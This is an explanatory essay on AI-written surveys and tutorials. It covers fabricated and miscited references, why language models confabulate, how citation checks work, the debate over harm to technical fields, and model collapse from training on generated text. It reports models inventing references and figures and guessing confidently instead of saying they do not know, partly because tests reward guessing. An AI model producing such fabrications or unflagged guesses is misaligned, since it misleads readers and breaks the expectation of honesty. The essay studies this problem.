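# AI-written secondary literature and its effects on technical fields and on future training data

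## What secondary literature does and how AI-written text goes wrong

Secondary literature reports, summarises or explains other people's work. The papers that first report that work are the primary literature. In technical fields, secondary literature includes survey and review papers, tutorials, industry reports and blog posts in which engineers explain a new method. Language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write a good deal of it. Some of their text is accurate, but some has no source, gives figures that don't come from any measurement, or cites papers that don't exist. The text then reaches people who want to learn a field and later language models, which developers train largely on text from the web.

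The most formal kind of secondary literature is the review paper. Smyth and Cunningham (2025), in *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?*, sort reviews into three types. A systematic review follows an explicit method for finding and selecting studies, so another team could repeat it. A meta-analysis pools the numbers from several studies into one estimate. A narrative review is looser and leaves room for an expert's judgement. Narrative reviews made up 61% of the roughly 643,000 reviews that Smyth and Cunningham found among almost 17 million journal articles. Tutorials and blog posts follow no set method, and usually no editor or referee reads them before they appear.

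### What readers use it for

Newcomers read surveys to learn which results matter and how they fit together. Specialists also read them to keep up with neighbouring topics, because nobody can read everything published even on their own topic. For many results, therefore, most readers see only the summary. There is little direct evidence for this, but several indirect measures suggest it.

*The Bibliometric Properties of Article Readership Information* (2009) used the usage logs of the Astrophysics Data System, an online database of astronomy papers. It reports that around the year 2000, each instalment of a yearly review of astrophysics was the database's most-read article in the year after it came out, although no paper had cited any of the four instalments studied. Reviews also draw citations away from the work they cover. In *Creative Destruction*, McMahan and McFarland (2021) used a sample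 of 5.9 million journal articles to study how a paper's citations change after it is discussed in an Annual Reviews journal, which commissions articles from leading experts. Their model predicts that the median paper loses nearly 40% of its future citations per review, because later authors tend to cite the review instead, though about 30% of papers gain at least a little. This study measured citations rather than reading, and its findings on invited expert reviews may not apply to blog posts.

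Citing a paper does not show that the author opened it. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2002) found 196 misprints in 4,300 citations of one famous physics paper. Only 45 of the misprints were different, and 78 authors had made the same mistake in a page number. Two people rarely mistype a four-digit number identically by chance, so most of the 78 must have copied the reference from someone else's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that about 20% of citing authors had consulted the original. The estimate assumes that people who copy a reference have not read the paper, which will be wrong in some cases.

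References make this reliance on summaries tolerable. A reference names the work that a claim comes from, so a doubtful reader can check the claim against it. Few readers do, and the rest trust that the cited work exists and that the author took the claim from it.

### How a language model writes a reference

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, and adds it to the text, then the process repeats. The model generates a whole survey this way, including the reference list. Unless the developer has attached a search tool, it does this without looking anything up.

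In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) describes a case where this led to a fabricated reference. Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without search, for recent papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis. The model returned an entry with four authors, the year 2010, a title beginning "RFM and CLV", a journal, a volume and a page range. Some of the surnames, the opening of the title and the journal's name come from real publications, while the rest of the title and the numbers seem to have no source. Each part was a likely continuation of the part before it. Because references follow a rigid format that appears millions of times in the training text, the model gets the format right even when the content is wrong.

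How often a model gets content right depends heavily on how much training text covered it. Niimi checked 100 model-generated computer science references by hand and found that 15 were fully correct, 68 pointed to a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper. The more citations a paper had, the more accurately the model reproduced its reference. The model got titles and first authors right for moderately cited papers, but journal names and page numbers only for very famous ones.

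Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, turned the pattern into a formula. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from broad fields with millions of publications to niches with fewer than 50, and scored each reference between 0 and 1. The scores roughly follow

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters in the model (the adjustable numbers that training sets), S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted α, β and γ to the data. A tenfold increase in model size or in the literature on a topic thus adds a fixed amount inside the brackets, which matters most for middling scores and little near either end. The two quantities account for 60% of the variation across 16 models of known size. *PhantomBench*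 (2026) cites several earlier studies with the same result for facts in general: the rarer a concept is in the training data, the likelier a model is to make something up about it. This is awkward for technical fields, since a narrow topic with few papers is exactly where a reader has most need of a guide.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a two-part explanation for why a model produces a false reference when it could produce none. The first part concerns facts that follow no pattern, which a model has either memorised or not. The paper's main example is birthdays, and an article's page numbers are similar. For such facts, the paper derives a minimum error rate after the initial training on a large body of text. This rate is roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in that text, which statisticians use to estimate how many facts the text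 missed. If 20% of birthdays occur exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The other part is how developers grade models afterwards. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so a developer who optimises for such tests ends up with a model that guesses. When Kalai and colleagues asked three models without search for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles and years, all wrong.

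Fabrication also depends on whether the prompt asks for references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models the same topical questions with and without a request for references. The 3,030 answers given without the request contained no formal references. Naser concludes that the prompt causes the fabrication. This does little to protect secondary literature, because anyone who asks for a survey or a literature review is asking for references.

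### What changes when the model can search

Many assistants can now search the web. In this technique, called retrieval, the model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the software adds their text to the model's input. The model then continues writing one token at a time, as before. Because the correct title and authors are now in the input, they are by far the most likely thing for it to write next.

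Search reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded) the titles and lead authors of 931 papers and asked for full bibliographic entries. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. The share of correct fields fell from 92.7% for much-cited papers to 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, even though the models nearly always ran a search for the recent ones. Most of the errors were omissions, and 1.8% of fields were invented outright. Because every prompt supplied a real title, the test can't show how often a model with search cites a work that doesn't exist.

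Search also introduces errors. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of web addresses were invented. It also cites earlier tests in which the linked page supported the claim in 78% to 94% of cases, depending on the system. The trend is probably away from references that lead nowhere and towards real ones that contain errors. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce a wholly nonexistent reference, though its references still had extra words, incorrect authors and invalid identifiers.

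### Five faults

The examples in the table are made up. They concern an imaginary paper by Okafor and Lindqvist, "Sparse Routing for Small Translation Models" (2024), which found that a technique called sparse routing cut training time by 18% on German–English text and measured nothing else.

| Fault | Made-up example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim with no source | "Engineers widely regard sparse routing as the safest choice for small models." | The reader cannot find out which engineers, or whether there are any. |
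| Invented figure | "Sparse routing improves translation accuracy by 23.4%." | Nobody measured accuracy. |
| Nonexistent reference | "Lindqvist and Amadi (2023), 'A Survey of Sparse Routing', Journal of Translation Systems 14(2)." | Nobody wrote this article. |
| Real reference with wrong details | "Okafor and Lindström (2022), 'Sparse Routing for Small Translation Models'." | The paper exists, but the second author and the year are wrong. |
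| Miscitation | "Okafor and Lindqvist (2024) showed that sparse routing cuts training time for every language pair." | The paper tested one pair. |

The faults overlap, since an invented figure attributed to a real paper is also a miscitation. The line between a nonexistent reference and a real one with wrong details depends on the definition used, which affects every count. Bienz and colleagues keep a separate category for rephrased titles, where a similar paper by the listed authors appears at the listed place. *CiteAudit* (2026), a set of test cases for checking tools, labels any reference with errors in two or more fields as hallucinated. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), on the computing education literature, calls a reference hallucinated only when its bibliographic content is false and repeated searches have failed to find it.

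### What a program can check

References are easier to check than the rest of a text because, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a cited work either exists or does not, and a program can look up its title. But these lookups produce false alarms. In their audit of 111 million references, a first comparison with two large databases matched 95.1%. Most of the remainder were non-academic items or titles that the software had parsed badly, and cleaning these up cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. Even then, Zhao and colleagues only estimate how far the unmatched rate has risen above its level before ChatGPT, and do not call any single unmatched reference invented. Bienz and colleagues, who wanted to judge each reference individually, had to check about five to ten per paper by hand.

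Lookup may also confirm a false reference if enough people have copied it. Zhao and colleagues accept a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, but Bienz and colleagues warn that nonexistent works can enter such indexes once someone has cited them.

Detecting a miscitation requires reading both the citing text and its source. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides miscitations into nine categories. A fairly literal comparison reveals four of them, such as a changed number or a reversed finding. Another four require an understanding of the source: the citing sentence may generalise too far, narrow the finding too much, go partly beyond the evidence or have no support at all. The ninth is a catch-all. The eight language models tested had most difficulty with the categories that require understanding. Human annotators did not always agree with each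 other, scoring 0.76 and 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Many of the errors in the paper's collection are deliberate distortions of correct citations, so it can show which errors are hard to spot but not how common they are.

Claims and figures without a source are in some ways the worst case. A program can flag a sentence that gives a number without a reference, but it cannot tell whether anyone made the measurement. A reader who fails to find the original has not proved that none exists.

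### How the text reaches a model

Web pages and preprints (papers that researchers post before or without peer review) reach a model by two routes. The slower one is through the pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which a model first learns. The leading companies say little about how they build their corpora, but *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) describes a public one called DCLM-Baseline.

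1. A crawler follows links and saves copies of pages. Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that does this about once a month. Preprints can also come in bulk: Niimi notes that Meta's LLaMA corpus included papers from the arXiv server.
2. Extraction software strips out the page code and keeps the text. For DCLM this gave 240 trillion tokens from pages collected before 2023.
3. Simple rules discard pages that are not in English, repeat themselves heavily or lack everyday words such as "the" and "of". In a sample that Mohri and colleagues processed, 13% of the text survived these and similar rules.
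4. Further software removes duplicates, and a quality classifier, a small program that scores each page, decides which of the rest to keep. That left 2.1%.
5. In training, the developers run the model over the remaining text and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

None of these steps involves opening a reference or comparing a number with its source. A fluent survey in standard English therefore has a good chance of passing them whether or not its contents are true, although researchers disagree about how much false text the filters remove. If many pages repeat a false claim in different words, the duplicate filter may miss them, and training then reinforces the claim as it would a true one.

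Retrieval is the faster route. A page can turn up in a search without surviving any of this, and a model can draw on it within days of its appearance, or sooner. Bienz and colleagues traced one nonexistent reference in a 2025 conference paper to an upload on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can post a manuscript. The upload had bullet points instead of paragraphs, and its figures were empty. It appeared on the day of the conference's submission deadline, and the same profile has since added 40 similar papers, which a search tool treats like any other pages.

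The remaining questions are how such writing affects the fields it describes, whose members learn from it and cite it, and how it affects the models trained on it.

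## Two views of what AI-written summaries do to technical fields

Researchers disagree about how much harm AI-written summaries do to the fields they cover. Some argue that the summaries degrade the literature as a whole, because good overviews become hard to find among poor ones and the people who could check them run out of time. Others argue that the harm is limited, because scholarly writing contained plenty of errors before language models and many faulty references change no conclusion. They add that the same tools save researchers time and help some of them publish. Several of the studies below supply evidence for both views.

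### The case that the literature is getting worse

The argument begins with how much work it took to write a survey before language models. The author had to read dozens or hundreds of papers, decide which ones mattered and work out how they fitted together. People who knew little about a field could rarely do this, so a long, orderly survey was some evidence that its author knew the subject, and readers could use that evidence without checking anything. A model can now draft a survey in minutes for someone who has read none of the papers, so the number of surveys grows much faster than the number of people able to judge them.

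Suppose a topic has five good surveys and five poor ones, and a newcomer who cannot tell them apart reads them in random order. On average, the newcomer reaches a good one on about the second try. If another 90 poor surveys appear and the five good ones stay the same, the average rises to about the seventeenth try.

*Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is happening in computer science. The title refers to a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers send a website so many requests that it cannot answer its real visitors. The team collected 10,063 computer science papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2020 and 2024 with a word such as "survey", "review", "overview" or "taxonomy" in the title. The number of these papers grew every year, and faster from about 2022. Their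 average score on an AI-text detector, which estimates how likely it is that a model wrote a text, jumped after 2022. Two other detectors gave different scores but a similar trend, and on one of them the average rose by 19% from 2021 to 2022 and by 71% the year after. The number of authors who posted more than three such papers in a month with fewer than two collaborators also rose every year.

These figures do not measure what share of the surveys a model wrote. An average detector score is not a share, and Lin and colleagues give no error rate for their detector. Scores on the two other detectors rose by 16% and 23% between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out, so the detectors probably respond to something besides AI writing. Choosing surveys by title keywords is also imprecise. It would include a questionnaire study called "A Survey of 300 Developers" or a paper about code review, and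 it would miss a survey called "Recent Advances in Machine Translation". If such mistakes are about equally common each year, they distort the total more than the trend. But the trend is hard to interpret because the team does not compare it with the growth of computer science papers in general.

The evidence that surveys have become repetitive is more direct. Lin and colleagues found more than five reviews of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software, published within about a month. In samples of surveys on similar topics, the overlap between reference lists was under 40% before 2022 and over 60% afterwards. They suspect that models keep drawing on the same prominent papers. But the samples were small (one comparison used ten surveys), and human authors would also cite the same papers if a topic were new and had few important ones. Lin and colleagues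 also worry that students who see so many surveys will think a topic is exhausted, and that poor surveys will cite each other until they look authoritative, but they have not measured either effect.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether good writing still indicates good work, using 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv and SSRN, which mainly covers the social sciences. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then used the differences in word frequency between the originals and the rewrites to flag later abstracts that a model had probably helped to write. They treated authors as AI adopters from their first flagged paper onwards. Adopters went on to post 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more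 on SSRN than similar authors who had not adopted AI.

They then scored each preprint's prose for complexity, using sentence length and syllables per word, and checked whether the preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to have been published if they showed no sign of AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference followed the same pattern. An editor who takes elaborate prose as a sign of care will therefore tend to pick the weaker papers among the AI-assisted ones. Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors to rely on authors' reputations and institutions instead.

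The reversal concerns differences among AI-assisted papers and does not show that they are worse on average than other papers. The study also does not establish that AI caused the extra output. Some adopters might have written more anyway, and an author in a productive spell posts more papers that the detector could flag. The data also cover all kinds of preprints, not just surveys, and end before much stronger models arrived.

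Software developers have a similar complaint, which *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) describes as a tragedy of the commons. The phrase comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's example of a shared pasture. Each herder who adds a cow gets all the benefit, while all the herders share the damage to the grass, so each keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. In software, the shared resource is the time of people who know enough to review other people's work. A contributor can generate a change to a program in minutes and gets credit for it, but a reviewer, often a volunteer, has to work out whether it is correct. One team in the study had six reviewers for 30 proposed changes a day.

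This argument applies even when the text is accurate. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their rewards for security reports in January 2026 because plausible but baseless AI-generated reports took up too much time. Baltes and colleagues note that by October, the maintainer Daniel Stenberg found that invented reports had largely disappeared. Accurate ones still arrived in large numbers, and many were repetitive and hundreds of lines long. On the security list for the Linux kernel, different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs.

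It is less clear how far the argument applies to surveys and tutorials. A maintainer has to check every security report in case it is real, whereas nobody has to read a survey. Developers in the study said that public tutorials and documentation were getting worse, which matters because learners may copy an error before they know enough to recognise it. But Baltes and colleagues drew on 1,154 posts from 15 online discussions in which people used the phrase "AI slop". A search for that phrase mostly finds people who already have a complaint, so the posts show what developers object to but not how common the problem is.

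### The case that the harm is limited

People who doubt that AI-written text does much damage point out that the older literature was also full of errors. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2026) cites a pooled analysis in which almost 17% of quotations in medical publications were inaccurate. About half of those errors were major, such as citing a source that did not support the claim at all. The repeated misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury traced suggest that many authors also copied references from each other without opening the papers. An error rate for AI-written surveys is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for human-written ones.

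Many faulty references also do not affect a paper's conclusions. Resnik and Hosseini, who study research ethics, start from the US government's definition of research data as the recorded facts necessary to validate a finding. Most references do not meet this definition. Authors use them to give credit, supply background or justify a method, and the experiment's validity does not depend on them. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes a dentistry paper that cited a garbled version of a real preprint. A co-author said that the reference came from a language model and did not affect the conclusions, and the journal corrected it.

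According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the former journal editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara do not accept this distinction. They want journals to retract any paper with an invented reference, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. Resnik and Maxim Topaz, who led the analysis, would retract a paper only if the invented reference is central to its findings. Topaz found just one or two invented references in 91% of the affected papers and thinks many were honest mistakes.

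The benefits to researchers are easier to see, though much of the evidence comes from companies that sell the tools. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists for *AI in Science*, a study with mostly Google authors. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and reported spending most of that time on more research. These estimates may be off, because people are not always good at judging how long a task would otherwise have taken. In *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study of 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages. Scientists who use a tool this heavily to get through the literature probably find it useful, even if some of its summaries are wrong.

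Authors who write in a second language seem to gain the most. Kusumegi and colleagues used names and institutions to estimate who was likely to be a native English speaker. Among authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, AI adoption was associated with increases in output of 43.0% on arXiv, 89.3% on bioRxiv and 88.9% on SSRN. Among those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the increases ranged from 23.7% to 46.2%. Names are a crude guide to language, but one would expect this gap if the models mainly make it easier to write in English. Some of the extra papers may contain sound research that would otherwise have appeared later or not at all.

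The same study found that adopters cited more widely. They were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months younger on average and had slightly fewer citations. This fits poorly with the claim that models send everyone to the same famous papers, although Lin and colleagues studied surveys and Kusumegi's team studied preprints in general. The wider citing may not be an improvement. Lin and colleagues complain that AI-generated surveys leave out influential papers and cite obscure ones, and the lower average citation count of the cited works could reflect either better searching or worse judgement. The result could not include invented references, because the researchers counted only citations that they could confirm as real, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' article *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality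 Is a Question* (2026).

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for limited harm. The researchers searched the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines for trends that changed direction or speed in 2022. Some words, such as "underscore" and "establish", became much more common, but the variety of vocabulary within papers followed its earlier trend, and the density of technical terms kept rising as before. Computer science papers had been growing more alike in topic since 2015, and after 2022 this slowed slightly if anything. Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to converge faster after 2022, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases from licence notices and other standard statements. A study that lacked the earlier data and left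 those phrases in could easily have attributed both trends to ChatGPT.

Bekkerman and colleagues measured how papers are written, though, not whether they are true. A survey full of invented figures could use a varied vocabulary and plenty of technical terms. Their averages also cover all papers, so a sharp decline among surveys could go unnoticed, and the data include only three yearly points after 2022. The study is evidence against the idea that AI has already transformed scientific writing in general, but it provides much less evidence about the accuracy of secondary literature.

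The last argument concerns remedies. When arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month in October 2026, the biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objected that volunteer moderators' time would now determine how much science enters the record. In *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, Hahnel (2026) writes from experience at the research repository Figshare that an overloaded system does not prove that more publishing is bad. An outsider who develops a theory with a chatbot may be wrong or may repeat old work, but outsiders did both before chatbots. A rule for everybody hurts outsiders more than professors, who have other ways to reach readers. But a limit of two papers a month will rarely affect a beginner. Rules that require a journal's approval before a survey can go online are a bigger obstacle to someone without a record or contacts.

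### How each side answers the other

Those who think the literature is getting worse reply that the comparison with older errors ignores the number of papers. If authors write a third more papers and the error rate stays the same, there are a third more errors. Some of the errors are also of a new kind, such as references to sources that don't exist. A reader who doubts a quotation can check it against the source, but a made-up reference has no source to check. Resnik and Hosseini know of no reported case in which a person made up a reference without AI.

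Resnik and Hosseini distinguish references that matter from references that don't, and they say that a survey's references matter. A review article reaches its findings by collecting and interpreting other papers, so its references are its data. They imagine a review of a drug's side effects in which five of 100 articles mention a particular reaction. If a model invented those five, the author has fabricated the evidence for that reaction. Resnik and Hosseini would call this research misconduct under US rules if the author did not check the model's output, because not checking showed indifference to a known risk. The argument fits systematic reviews best. A tutorial may have no findings in this sense, but its references still matter to a student who follows them to learn the subject. Topaz's team found a 57% higher rate of invented references in review articles than in other papers.

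A researcher who drafts a survey with AI in an afternoon saves weeks, but may leave every careful reader to do the checks the researcher skipped. Codreanu and colleagues themselves report a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI output. Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to AI, for instance to ask for a correction. The output from the other two thirds may have been fine, or the scientists may have checked it outside the chat, but much of it may also have gone unchecked.

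The more optimistic side can answer that readers find surveys by asking colleagues, following citations from papers they trust and checking who the author is, so a poor survey may have hardly any readers. These methods work well for specialists but less well for newcomers, who need surveys most and have the fewest colleagues to ask. They also favour established authors over the outsiders whom the optimists want to protect.

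Another answer is that generic surveys have lost much of their purpose, because anyone can ask a chatbot for a basic overview. Lin and colleagues accept that a survey offering only an overview has little value, and conclude that surveys should now explain why methods work and how they relate. However, a chatbot with a search tool takes its overview partly from whatever surveys and blog posts it finds, so it may repeat the faults of poor ones.

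The two sides disagree less about remedies than their rhetoric suggests. Baltes and colleagues do not want to ban AI. Drawing on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that sustained pastures and fisheries by setting and enforcing their own rules, they propose that software contributors show how they tested a change before anyone reviews it, whether or not they used AI. Lin and colleagues suggest shared online surveys in which a model adds new papers within hours and experts correct and reorganise the result. Hahnel, who defends open publishing, wants AI to help authors check their work before they ask others to. All three proposals shift checking towards the author or share it out, but none does much to address bloggers who ignore the rules.

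### What would decide the question

Much of the dispute turns on four quantities: how much AI-written secondary literature there is, how often its claims are wrong, how many of the wrong claims matter to people who rely on them, and how many get past the checks. Multiplied together, they give a rough count of the harmful errors that reach readers:

harmful errors = number of claims × share that are wrong × share of those that matter × share of those that checks miss

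If 1,000 surveys make 100 claims each, 5% of the claims are wrong, a fifth of the wrong ones matter, and checks miss half of those, the surveys contain 500 harmful errors. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why the two sides can look at the same studies and disagree. Because the factors are multiplied, the harm is small if even one of them is close to zero.

The existing evidence does not settle any of these factors. The amount of AI-written text is uncertain because detector scores like those of Lin and colleagues cannot be converted into a share unless the detector's error rate is known. A fair test of the error rate in AI-written surveys would count unsupported claims in them and in human-written surveys on the same topics. The effect of an error depends on how readers use it, and a wrong number in an introduction may have no effect until someone uses it to choose a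 method.

Checks are probably strongest at large publishers. The head of Grounded AI, which sells a reference-checking tool, told Naddaf and Quill that the tool flags about ten times as many potentially problematic references in submissions as in published work. This suggests that publishers stop many of them. Tutorials and blog posts get no comparable screening.

The sum leaves out the reader's time, which is the main burden in the commons argument. More and longer text takes more time to read even if every claim in it is right, as happened with the accurate but unwieldy reports to curl. Better models should make fewer errors, but they also make it easier to write more. The optimists could therefore be right about errors, and readers could still have too much to sort through.

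## The case that models trained on AI-written text get worse

The training data for language models includes surveys and blog posts, and many researchers expect new models to get worse as earlier models write more of that text. Their argument applies even if the text is accurate. A model's output is a finite sample of what it has learned, so it leaves some things out. A second model trained only on that output therefore learns less than the first, and a third trained only on the second's output learns less still.

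In *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues named this process "model collapse", which they had first called "model dementia". They distinguish an early stage, when a model loses rare cases, from a late stage, when its output barely resembles the original data and often varies little. Later papers define the term differently.

### Losing a number from a die

Druck and Smith illustrate the mechanism in *RAG Collapse* (2026) with ten rolls of a fair die. Each roll has a 5/6 chance of not showing a 2, so the chance of never seeing a 2 is (5/6)^10, or about 16%. If someone then weights a new die to match ten rolls that included no 2, the new die can never show a 2.

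The same can happen to any of the six numbers, and the chance that at least one is missing after ten rolls is about 73%. A third die, weighted to match ten rolls of the second, may lose another number. A lost number cannot come back, so eventually only one remains. Shumailov and colleagues show that each number's chance of being the last one left equals its probability on the first die, which is one in six if that die is fair.

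Words in a body of text behave the same way if the model reproduces their frequencies exactly. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long a word should last. If it occurs λ times in the original text and every round produces the same amount of new text, then

chance that the word survives k rounds ≥ 1 − e^(−λ/k)

A word that occurs once has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round and about a 16% chance of lasting ten rounds, while a word that occurs 100 times is almost certain to last ten. The researchers saw the same pattern when they repeatedly retrained simple models, which predict each word from the few before it, on Wikipedia text.

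Researchers call the rare cases in a body of data its tail. Much technical knowledge is in the tail, since a method that only three papers describe is rare in any corpus the size of the web. The formula also depends on how often the word occurs, not on the size of the corpus, so adding a trillion tokens about other subjects makes no difference to a fact that appears once.

The die is only a rough guide to language models. Unlike a table of frequencies, a neural network can give some probability to a sentence that was not in its training data, so a rare fact need not vanish as abruptly as the 2. However, the software that picks each token often favours the more likely ones, which removes rare cases faster than chance would. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists low "temperature", a common setting that makes output less random, among the causes of model collapse.

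### How a bell curve narrows and drifts

The die can only lose numbers, but a bell curve (a normal or Gaussian distribution) can also end up in the wrong place. Two numbers describe it: the mean, which is its centre, and the variance σ², which is the average squared distance from the mean. The standard deviation σ is the square root of the variance.

As a made-up example of repeated training, suppose that papers report how much training time a technique saves, and that the savings follow a bell curve with a mean of 18% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

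1. Take n savings from the original curve.
2. Calculate their mean and variance. These two estimates are the whole model.
3. Draw n new savings from a bell curve with that mean and variance, and throw the old ones away.
4. Return to step 2.

The obvious way to estimate the variance is to add up the squared distances from the sample's own mean and divide by n. The result is slightly too small on average, because a sample's own mean lies closer to its numbers than the true mean does. The shortfall is a factor of 1 − 1/n, and every round applies it again:

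expected variance after t rounds = (1 − 1/n)^t × σ²

With 100 savings per round and 100 rounds, this is 0.99^100, or about 0.37 of the original. The curve is now much narrower, and most of the unusually large and small savings are gone.

Statisticians correct the shortfall by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The expected variance then stays at σ² however many rounds there are, but the mean still goes wrong. The mean of n savings misses the true mean by a little, with an expected squared error of σ²/n. The next round has no access to the true mean, so it makes a new error of the same expected size around a centre that is already off. The errors are as likely to go up as down and do not depend on each other's direction, so their expected squares add up:

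expected squared error of the mean after t rounds = (t/n) × σ²

For n = t = 100, this equals σ². A typical error is then about one standard deviation, so the model's estimate of the average saving might be 13% or 23%.

A model that has narrowed produces only savings close to one value and has lost the unusual results, while a model that has drifted still produces a range of savings, but around the wrong centre. Correcting the narrowing can make the drift worse. If the model divides by n when it estimates the variance, the shrinking variance also shrinks each step that the mean takes, and the mean's expected squared error levels off at σ². If it divides by n − 1 to correct the estimate, that error grows without limit.

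In the best-known theorem on the subject, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that with the corrected estimate, the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit while the variance shrinks to zero. The vanishing tails do not cause the growing distance. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the distance has one part for the mean and another for the spread, and that only the part for the mean grows indefinitely.

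Suresh and colleagues prove that in any single run of the bell-curve process, the variance goes to zero with probability 1, even though its expected value stays the same. The expected value is an average over many runs, and a few runs with an enormous variance can keep that average constant while the variance shrinks in the rest. If each round multiplied the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the average factor would be 1, but one rise and one fall together would leave only 75% of the variance. For n = t = 100, the median run keeps about 36% of the original variance, so in practice the correction does little to prevent narrowing.

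Suresh and colleagues found that the number of rounds until the variance disappears grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, so they expect collapse to be slow with large samples. If each round used a sample of one million, 100 rounds without the correction would reduce the expected variance by only 0.01%. If the sample size starts at n and doubles every round, retraining can continue forever without the mean's expected squared error exceeding 2σ²/n. Ott (2025) likewise concludes in *Context Collapse* that such simple models collapse unless the data grow fast enough or the developers keep the old data. These results are more reassuring about the broad features of a large corpus, such as ordinary grammar, than about rare facts, because the sample that matters for a rare fact is the handful of pages on which it appears.

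### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Shumailov's team also ran the process on a language model, and the idea reached a wide audience when *Nature* published a version of their work in July 2024. They used Meta's OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters and was small even then. They first trained it further on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen real text, from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 corresponds to guessing among 34 equally likely tokens.

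The researchers then took each block of 64 tokens from the original articles and had the model write the next 64. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the real one. The next generation of the model trained on the artificial text and wrote another dataset, and so on for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times with no real text after the start, and five times with a random 10% of the original data mixed in every round.

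Without real data, the models lost 20 to 28 points of perplexity. Shumailov and colleagues describe the loss with 10% real data as minor. *Training on Generated Data Skews Model Performance* reports a perplexity of 53 for the ninth generation without real data and 37 with it. The real data may not explain the whole gap, because the models that had it also made ten passes over their training text instead of five.

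The paper shows the generations in between only in a graph, which readers have described differently. *Training on Generated Data Skews Model Performance* reports that successive generations got worse, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues see perplexity rise early and then level off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. A plateau would mean that training on generated text makes models worse only at first, rather than with every further generation. Nine generations are too few to rule out either outcome in the long run.

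Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a paragraph about churches but muddled the dates. The ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Because such repetition is a common fault of small models, the researchers checked whether it was causing the decline. When they penalised repeated phrases during generation, the perplexity doubled.

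They also used the first model to score how likely the later generations' text was. Later generations wrote more and more text that the first model rated as very likely, as one would expect if rare cases were disappearing. But they also wrote some sentences that the first model would almost never have produced. The researchers attribute these to mistakes that one generation made and the next one learned.

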